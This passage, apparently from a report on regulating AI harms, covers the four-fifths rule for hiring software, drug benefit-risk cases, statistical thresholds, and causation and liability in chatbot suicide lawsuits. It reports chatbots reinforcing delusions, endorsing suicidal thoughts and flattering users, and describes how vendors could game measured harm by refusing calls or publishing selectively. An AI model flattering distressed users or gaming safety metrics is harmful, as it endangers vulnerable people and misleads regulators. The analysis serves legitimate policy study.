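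A significance test alone would miss some large differences in small companies. If an employer selects 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the rates are again 60% and 30%, but *z* is only about 1.3. The agencies said this was why they relied mainly on the simpler rule, which they called a rule of thumb and "not intended as a legal definition".

An employer that fails the rule can still defend its test as a business necessity by producing evidence that the test is valid, meaning that it measures something the job requires. Under the EEOC (2024) regulation, the employer's study should also look for suitable alternatives with less impact. Failing the rule therefore only starts an inquiry, and this limited role probably helped the rule survive for so long.

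### Hiring algorithms

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance that the agency later removed from its website, applied the four-fifths rule to software that scans résumés, scores video interviews or questions applicants by chatbot. It reused the figures of 48 in 80 and 12 in 40 for a personality test scored by an algorithm. The EEOC warned that passing the rule might not be enough, and suggested that employers ask software vendors whether they had also tested for statistical significance. It added that developers often produce several versions of an algorithm that work about equally well, and that an employer could be liable if it knew of a less discriminatory version and did not adopt it.

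The exception for small differences matters much more when there are many applicants. If software screens 10,000 people from each of two groups and selects 90% of one and 96% of the other, it passes the four-fifths rule but rejects 600 more people from the first group.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as if it were the whole law. Popular software for checking the fairness of AI systems calculates the ratio of selection rates between groups and labels it "disparate impact". In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove a case, and judges give more weight to significance tests. The rule also compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while a common software version compares a minority with the majority. If a small group has the highest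 rate, the software may not show how far the other groups are behind.

New York City requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no pass mark. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission and publish an audit of disparate impact. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that these audits cover only race and gender, so a tool that rejects most disabled applicants could still get a clean audit. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one.

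### Managing the measured number

A company can meet a threshold without reducing the harm. Suppose the employer that selected 48 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women advertises the job so widely that 50 unqualified men also apply, and it rejects them all. Its selection rate for men falls to 48 in 130, or 37%, which raises the ratio to 0.81. The employer now passes, although it has hired the same people. It could also raise the ratio by discouraging weaker female candidates from applying. The guidelines address this second tactic by letting the agencies find adverse impact despite a passing ratio.

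According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), vendors of hiring software build their tools to satisfy the four-fifths rule from the start. Fewer applicants then suffer unequal treatment, which is the rule's purpose. But employers have to prove a test valid only if it has an adverse impact. Since even random selection would usually satisfy the rule, a tool can pass without identifying good workers, and the employer may never have to check whether it does.

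The medical advice line could lower its measured harm by refusing to discuss chest pain. Deaths after bad advice about chest pain would fall to zero, but nobody would count the callers who then waited until morning to seek care. A regulator could catch this by following up a random sample of all callers, including those the line turned away. The regulator could also require evidence of benefit, even from systems that stay under the harm limit.

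### The rule's legal status in December 2026

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, June 9, 2026) took up the 2025 executive order's objection that employers will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The department's concern applies to vendors who adjust a tool until the ratio reaches 0.8, though they could be doing so by removing an irrelevant question that held one group back.

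The opinion would turn a rule about effects into a way of proving intent, because unequal results would lead to liability only where they reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel also weakened the test of business necessity. In 2023 the EEOC had expected an employer to show that a selection method was "necessary to the safe and efficient performance of the job". Under the new reading, the method need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, a test that almost any hiring software bought for a business reason would meet.

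Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends the older approach. She chaired the EEOC when it began applying discrimination law to AI, and argues that under the law a machine, like any other screening method, must measure what the job requires. This standard seems the better basis for judging software whose decisions even the employer can't explain.

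Federal agencies have been abandoning the guidelines since June. OPM, the office that manages the federal workforce, removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department rescinded its copy on October 26 as part of a wider repeal described in Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*.

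The EEOC's version has apparently lasted a little longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposed repeal to the White House for review. The government's timetable, quoted in the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

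National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII, so rejected applicants could still sue even after a full repeal of the guidelines. However, a threshold has little force without data to check whether an employer has crossed it. In June the White House renewed approval for the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 30, 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), but a month later the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff.

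### How regulators weigh a medicine

Drug regulators judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for the people who would take it, rather than applying a single limit for acceptable harm. If the balance worsens, they can add a warning, restrict who may receive the drug, suspend sales or withdraw it.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, shows how difficult it can be to weigh a product's benefits against its harms. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach or gut problems, such as bleeding ulcers, per 100 patient-years, while patients on the older drug naproxen had 4.5. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected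 the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

A second trial did compare rofecoxib with a placebo, in people who had previously had growths in the bowel:

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

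Per 1,000 patients treated for a year, rofecoxib prevented about 24 stomach and gut problems compared with naproxen and caused about 7 heart attacks, strokes or similar events compared with a placebo. Subtracting one number from the other is a poor argument for keeping the drug, because the trials studied different patients and used different comparisons, and most people would rather have an ulcer than a stroke. Doctors could also prescribe an older painkiller instead, with a second drug to protect the stomach. In February 2005, advisers to the FDA voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market with restrictions, but Merck never brought it back.

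That same month, the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after three patients developed a rare brain infection. Two of them died. A later review estimated the risk of infection at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. In the main trial, disability worsened over two years in 17% of patients on the drug and 29% of those on a placebo, a difference of about 120 people per 1,000. The FDA allowed natalizumab back in 2006, but only for patients who enrolled in a monitoring programme. A fixed limit on deaths strict enough to ban an ordinary painkiller that killed one patient in a thousand would also have kept natalizumab from people with few other options.

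### Rates and totals

Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users seriously harms one user in a million each week. That is 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year. A rival with 200,000 weekly users harms 20 in a million, which is four people a week. A limit on the rate would be harder for the small company to meet, while a limit on the total would be harder for the large one.

The rate of harm is the better guide to which chatbot people should use. If all the large chatbot's users moved to a service as dangerous as the small one, 24,000 of them would suffer serious harm each week instead of 1,200. But the total is a better guide to where a regulator should send its investigators, because a repair that prevents a tenth of the harm would spare 120 people a week at the large company and one person every two or three weeks at the small one. It therefore makes sense to base reporting and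 investigation thresholds partly on the total, and decisions about bans mainly on rates and alternatives.

Rofecoxib also did harm that was rare per patient but large in total. Fewer than one extra patient in a hundred had a heart attack, stroke or similar event per year of treatment, an increase that an individual doctor would hardly notice. But millions of Americans took the drug, and in 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

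Widespread use of one system can also make each error worse for the person affected. Suppose five employers each reject half their applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant who tries all five has about a 3% chance of five rejections. If all five use the same software and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 50%. Each employer's selection rate and four-fifths ratio are unchanged, so a regulator would have to look across employers to see the harm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls such a system a bottleneck and argues that existing disparate-impact rules do not fully address it.

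### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold based on limited data will sometimes lead a regulator to restrict a safe system or leave a harmful one in use. Suppose the nurses' rate of 10 serious harms per 10,000 chest-pain calls is the acceptable level, and the insurer reviews the AI after its first 10,000 such calls. At 900 a month, that takes about eleven months. The AI might be as safe as the nurses, or 50% more dangerous. The insurer can choose how many harms it will tolerate before it restricts the AI:

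| Restrict the AI after | Chance of restricting it if it is as safe as the nurses | Chance of leaving it alone if it is 50% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more harms | 5% | 57% |
| 13 or more harms | 21% | 27% |

Moving the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Only more data can reduce both, and callers bear the risk while the insurer collects that data. The 5% convention used in most research protects mainly against false alarms, so the first limit would miss the dangerous system more often than not. If the restriction only means that a nurse calls patients back, a false alarm does little harm and the lower limit is better. If the insurer would have to close a phone line that many people rely on, the case for the higher limit is stronger.

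The insurer will probably not wait eleven months before looking at the figures, but each additional look increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied ten times to accumulating data, will raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Medical researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With ten equally spaced looks, a false-alarm rate of about 1% at each keeps the overall rate near 5%. The correction makes real harm slower to detect, so an insurer might use it only for decisions to close the line and treat uncorrected results as a reason to investigate.

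Companies can exploit repeated checks to make their systems look safer than they are. For example, a developer could check its harm rate every week and publish only when the rate has just fallen below the limit. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the dates and methods of the reviews in advance.

### What would count as necessity for AI

For a civilian AI system, the nearest equivalent of military necessity is the benefit people would lose if a regulator restricted it and they had to use an alternative. The company's revenue should count for little, just as an army cannot defend a cruel weapon on the grounds that its manufacturer needs the sales.

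The definition of necessity matters at least as much as any numerical threshold. The Justice Department now proposes a standard for hiring tests that requires only convenience or helpfulness. The insurer's advice line would easily meet that standard, since software is cheaper than nurses. Under the International Court of Justice's reading of unnecessary suffering, the insurer would have to show that the harm was unavoidable. It would fail whenever passing chest-pain calls to a nurse would prevent most of the deaths at a reasonable cost. The stricter reading is more suitable where the harm is severe and the people at risk gain little from the savings.

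Governments may also claim that they need a system to keep up with a rival state. This claim is closer to the original military argument and harder for outsiders to test, because the evidence will often be secret. It should at least specify what the system is needed for, since a government might need a powerful model for its cyber defences without needing the same model in a companion app for teenagers.

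The company that profits from a system should not be the only judge of whether it is necessary, and neither should a state that wants the system for itself, although states review their own weapons this way. Medicine regulation divides the work better. The manufacturer has to produce the evidence of benefit, a regulator decides, and outside experts often advise it in public. An AI regulator could also include people who have used the system or been harmed by it, since engineers have no special knowledge of how many wrong refusals of housing benefit are acceptable in exchange for faster decisions. Legislators could settle the most general questions, such as whether harm to children should count for more.

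The choice of judges can decide a close case. After the 17 to 15 vote on rofecoxib, the *New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 advisers had recently worked as consultants for makers of such painkillers. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against letting the drug return.

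## Attribution: whether the AI caused the harm and who answers for it

The placebo trial of rofecoxib showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but it could not show which of the 46 affected patients would have fallen ill anyway. Lawyers therefore separate general causation, meaning that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it did so in a particular case. A court that finds both must still decide who is answerable. It might be the company that made the product, another company that adapted or sold it, or the person who used it.

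All of these issues arise in lawsuits about chatbot users who died by suicide or harmed themselves. Causation is harder to establish here than in a car crash, because suicide usually has several causes and a chatbot company rarely learns what a user did after a conversation ended.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week.

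OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the result, and that its detection system produces false alarms. If 1,500 of every million users show these signs, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

Even a perfect count would only describe who talks to ChatGPT. It wouldn't show how ChatGPT affects them, because many people think about suicide without any chatbot being involved. In a 2023 American government survey, about 5% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 1.4% had made a plan. A weekly figure can't be compared directly with a yearly one, but 0.15% a week is not obviously higher than we should expect.

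Interpreting deaths requires the same caution. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the same people used it all year and died by suicide at the world's average rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect.

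This calculation assumes that ChatGPT's users have the same mix of ages as the world's population, but OpenAI's rules exclude children under 13, among whom suicide is very rare. The world rate among people aged 15 and over is about 12 per 100,000, which would raise the expected number to roughly 145,000. Users also differ from other people in where they live and how healthy they are.

A chatbot that raised its users' risk by 5% would cause about 5,400 extra deaths a year, and one that lowered it by 5% would prevent as many. Nobody could detect either effect from the total number of deaths, because the assumption about age by itself changes the expected number by about 37,000.

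OpenAI also reports that an update to its GPT-5 model led to an estimated 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about self-harm. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. If bad responses were causing harm, the update probably prevented some of it, but OpenAI measured only what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to users. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

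### Evidence on general causation

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size. Researchers would have to follow about half a million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the suicide rate from 9 to 18 per 100,000. To detect a 10% increase, they would have to follow more than 35 million.

Drug regulators had the same difficulty with antidepressants for children. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients and counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour instead of deaths. About 4% of patients on the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide, but the result was strong enough for the FDA to require a prominent warning.

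Chatbot research has not reached that stage. The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants then answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

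People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. The study randomly assigned the format and topic, so it supports causal conclusions about their effects, which were mostly small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. Compared with freely chosen conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

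The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than using none. It was also far too small to measure any effect on deaths. At the global average suicide rate, researchers would expect about 0.007 suicides among 981 people in four weeks.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a design choice. In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a language model so that some versions encouraged users more strongly to form a relationship with it. People enjoyed these versions at first, but their enjoyment faded while their attachment grew. A month of use did not discernibly improve their mental health. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that developers can make users more attached to a chatbot, but it does not show that attachment leads to self-harm.

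Surveys cover more people but have the same weakness as the usage figures in the MIT trial. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may have made some of them depressed, but depressed people may also turn to AI more often.

Case reports contain details that surveys leave out. Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis (loss of contact with reality), and her chat records show the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions disappeared after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medicine. They returned three months later,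 after she had stopped the medicine, restarted the stimulant and continued using chatbots intensively.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed their mental health, most often by reinforcing delusions. A few of the notes concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But the notes record what doctors or patients suspected, and the researchers had no comparison group.

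A 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues also found evidence of benefit. In it, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or waited for access. Symptoms improved more among those who received it. The researchers had built Therabot for treatment and monitored its messages, so the result does not apply directly to a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses alone. The trial does show that the average effect of talking to a chatbot could be good or bad depending on the design.

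### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. He had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, mostly without experiments on people. He did not mean the list as a set of rules, and said that none of the nine could give indisputable proof. Applied to chatbots and self-harm, they give a mixed picture:

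| Consideration | What it asks | Evidence on chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the risk among users? | There is no reliable relative risk |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Case reports describe similar patterns, but the trials measured other outcomes |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | Weak, since self-harm has many causes |
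| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Chat records can show this, but distress may have come before the chatbot |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users are lonelier, but they chose how much to use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | A chatbot that agrees with hopeless or deluded thoughts could strengthen them |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | News coverage of suicides can affect suicide rates, so words can matter |
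| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Design affects attachment; trials have been too small to study self-harm |
| Analogy | Do similar things cause similar harm? | People have encouraged others to harm themselves through messages |

We have a stronger case for how chatbots could contribute to self-harm than for how much they do. It is reasonable to think some have contributed to it in some vulnerable users, but we don't know how often, or whether chatbots prevent more self-harm than they cause.

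Developers could do much better research than outsiders. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and compare the two groups. If users agreed to let researchers link their accounts to hospital records, the comparison could cover real injuries. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the study would be very large even if only a small share volunteered.

### Judging a single case

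Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient can use a scoring system, the best known of which is the ten-question Naranjo scale (1981). A case gets 2 points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved after the patient stopped, and 2 if it returned when the patient took the drug again. A plausible alternative cause subtracts a point, and ruling out alternatives adds 2. The drug is rated a definite cause of the reaction if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less.

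The scale wasn't designed for chatbots, but the case of the woman who believed she was talking to her brother is a useful test of it. Her delusions began after intensive use (2 points), went away in hospital (1) and returned with continued use (2), and her doctors confirmed them directly (1). The stimulant and lack of sleep are alternative causes (−1). This generous scoring gives 5, or "probable". A stricter assessor would not count the return of her symptoms, because she had also stopped one medicine and restarted another. The total would then be 3, or "possible".

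The scale is much less useful when the person has died, because nobody can observe whether they improve after stopping use of the AI. Most of the remaining evidence is about timing and other possible causes, and families and companies will often disagree about both.

Chat records can strengthen or weaken a case. If a person first mentioned suicide after the chatbot had encouraged despair for weeks, the timing supports the family's claim. Evidence that the person had been saying the same things to friends for years supports the company's. Even complete records don't show what happened away from the screen.

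### The probability of causation

When a single case cannot be settled by examining it, courts sometimes rely on figures for a whole group. Suppose people who use a product suffer a harm at rate *R*₁, and similar people who do not use it suffer the harm at rate *R*₀. The relative risk (RR) is *R*₁ ÷ *R*₀. The product's extra harm is *R*₁ − *R*₀, so the share of users' harm due to the product is:

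PC = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) ÷ *R*₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

This share is called the probability of causation (PC). If the rate is 9 per 100,000 without the product and 12 with it, the relative risk is about 1.33. The product accounts for 3 of every 12 cases, so the probability that it caused a randomly chosen case is 25%.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
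| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

In most civil cases the claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. The formula reaches 50% when the relative risk is 2, so some American courts have looked for a relative risk above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in another Bendectin case two years later, though it said that a doubled risk was not a rigid test.

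Rofecoxib's relative risk of 1.92 gives a 48% probability that the drug caused a given claimant's illness. A court that relied only on this figure would reject every claim, although the drug caused almost half of the harm. At a relative risk of 2.1, it would accept every claim, although 48% of the claimants would have fallen ill anyway. The trial could not show whether the probability was above 50%, since its confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11 corresponds to probabilities from 16% to 68%. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims. Some legal scholars would avoid the cut-off by paying each claimant in proportion to the probability, which would be 48% of the damages in this case.

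The formula also assumes that the relative risk is causal and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If we treated the odds ratio of 1.3 from the survey of American adults as a relative risk, the formula would give a probability of roughly 23%, but this number would be meaningless if depression had led people to use AI.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10,000 are especially vulnerable. Without the chatbot, 10 of the vulnerable users and 80 of the others would die by suicide in a year. If the chatbot triples the risk for vulnerable users and doesn't change it for the rest, the deaths rise from 90 to 110. The overall relative risk is only 1.22, which gives an 18% probability that the chatbot caused any given death. For the death of a vulnerable user, the probability is 67%.

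Benefits can hide harm in the same way. If a chatbot saves 20 of the 90 people who would have died but leads 20 others to their deaths, the total is still 90. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot caused 22% of the deaths. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that the total may also stay the same if a product brings forward deaths that would have happened later in the same study period.

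For these reasons, the formula gives a minimum for the group as a whole, even in a well-run study. A relative risk above 2 is good evidence for a typical claimant, but one below 2 does not show that the product was harmless in a particular case. Courts do not yet have a relative risk for chatbots and self-harm.

### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots, which have invented personalities. Nolan (2026) explains in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* that both founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and that Google later rehired them.

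In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. She also let the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier proceed.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The case settled before a jury could consider whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and other courts do not have to follow the judge's early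 rulings.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that one of their claims is strict product liability. For this claim, the family must prove that ChatGPT was defective, for instance because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that the defect caused his death. They do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so strict liability resembles a standard based on effects, but it still requires proof of causation.

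In February 2026 the California courts combined the Raine case with others in a single proceeding (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and lists allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users harmful information. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the shared issue is whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. One judge can now handle pretrial work for all the cases, so lawyers won't have to argue about the same technical evidence in several counties.

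The proceeding was still growing in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join it. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge's reason was that the state cases would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

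Eight states also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. The eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving specific causation, because a state that shows OpenAI misled customers about a risk may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The state still needs evidence that the risk was real.

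### What the companies argue

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

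The earlier suicidal thoughts are important evidence against specific causation, because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without the chatbot. But under a long-standing rule of injury law, a defendant is responsible for the full injury even if the victim's existing weakness made it worse. He had also told the chatbot about the thoughts, which made the danger easier to foresee and can therefore strengthen a negligence claim.

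The 100 referrals are harder to interpret without the total number of messages and what else they contained. A nurse who gives good advice 100 times can still do serious harm with one dangerous answer. But the family's lawyers will quote the worst messages in their complaint, and a few bad sentences among thousands may have had little influence. Both sides have a reason to quote selectively, so a court needs to consider the whole conversation.

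Terms of use are a weaker defence if a company knows that people ignore them. A company that doesn't check users' ages should expect teenagers to use a product meant for adults. The defence is stronger against an adult who repeatedly uses deceptive prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it or caused the mental state that led to it. Hospitals can have such a duty, but holding a chatbot company liable for every user's death would discourage it from letting anyone discuss distress, and users with nobody else to talk to would lose something valuable. However, a company that markets a chatbot as a companion has encouraged people to rely on it, which makes the comparison with a hospital more plausible.

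The argument that the company could not have known is most persuasive when a user hurts someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI is right depends partly on what the gunman wrote to ChatGPT and what OpenAI's monitoring detected.

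Some cases involve people with no obvious earlier risk factors. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If a court accepts this, OpenAI could not rely on one of its main arguments from the Raine case, but that still would not prove that ChatGPT caused his death. American health officials found that about 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states in 2015 had no known mental health condition.

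### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user

If a court decides that a chatbot caused a death, several companies may have contributed to the death. Suppose one company develops a general language model. A second fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on affectionate conversations. A third deploys the result as a companion app and instructs it to keep users talking. A user then tells the app that he wants to die, and it replies that nobody else understands him.

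| Party | What it controlled | Evidence of its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training, safety tests, warnings to customers | Tests showing the same fault in the original model |
| Fine-tuner | Further training | Safeguards that worked before the further training and failed afterwards |
| Deployer | Instructions, age checks, crisis alerts, marketing | Alerts that it switched off or complaints that it ignored |
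| User | What he typed and how he responded | Deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, considered in light of his age and health |

Investigators could replay the conversation with different versions of the system to separate the companies' contributions. The following figures are invented:

| System | Dangerous replies per 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| Original model, neutral instructions | 10 |
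| Fine-tuned model, neutral instructions | 30 |
| Original model, deployer's instructions | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model, deployer's instructions | 200 |

Together, the fine-tuning and the instructions add 190 dangerous replies. Whichever we count first adds 20, and the other adds the remaining 170. Neither order is more correct, because most of the danger comes from the combination. Splitting the total equally gives 95 each, but a court might reasonably put more of the blame on the company that could have tested the combination before selling it, usually the deployer.

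Courts often spare the victim this argument by making companies jointly liable. The family can then recover all of its damages from any liable company, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. This helps when one company is bankrupt or abroad, but it also gives lawyers a reason to pursue the richest company even if its contribution was small. The rules vary by place. In California, for example, each defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for grief and suffering.

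AI agents that carry out tasks on their own make responsibility harder to trace. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, since the law treats them as property. The user never asked for any copying, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool.

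Mukherjee and Chang propose treating how the system operates as evidence of the choices people made. Its apparent goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safeguards indicate how much care its makers took. They would then draw a graph connecting every person, company and AI system that affected the outcome. Such a graph could stop a company from avoiding responsibility by claiming that its software acted independently. But the graph alone doesn't establish how much each connection matters, as the replay example shows. An agent's apparent goal may also be an accident of training that nobody chose.

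Without this kind of tracing, blame can fall on whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed to watch the road, but Uber had designed the system and decided to rely on one person to supervise it.

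### Updates and missing records

Replaying a conversation requires the exact model, its instructions, any stored information about the user and the settings that control randomness. Companies change all of these often. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users too much. Someone who reported using "GPT-4o" that spring could have been talking to any of several versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month that the court combined the cases about it. Outsiders can no longer test it there, so claimants depend on OpenAI to preserve the old versions and on the court to order access.

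Later improvements can also help show that an earlier product was unsafe. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards sometimes broke down and describes work to make them reliable in long conversations. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a difficult set of long conversations. A family could argue that the improvement proves a safer design was possible. American federal courts usually do not allow later repairs as evidence of an earlier defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. California's courts allow such evidence in strict-liability cases.

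The chat records may be unavailable. A user may have deleted them or used a temporary chat, and relatives may not know the password. Courts can order a company to hand over what it still has. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a case brought by a woman who said her former boyfriend was stalking her. A San Francisco judge set OpenAI a deadline in April to give her lawyers his chat logs. Such an order comes too late if the company has already deleted the records under its ordinary privacy rules.

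Keeping every conversation forever would create serious privacy risks. A company could instead record which model version and instructions were in use at any given time, which involves no personal information. It could then preserve conversations only when its systems detect a crisis or someone reports an injury.

### The EU's new rules on proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and counts medically recognised damage to mental health as an injury. As under American strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

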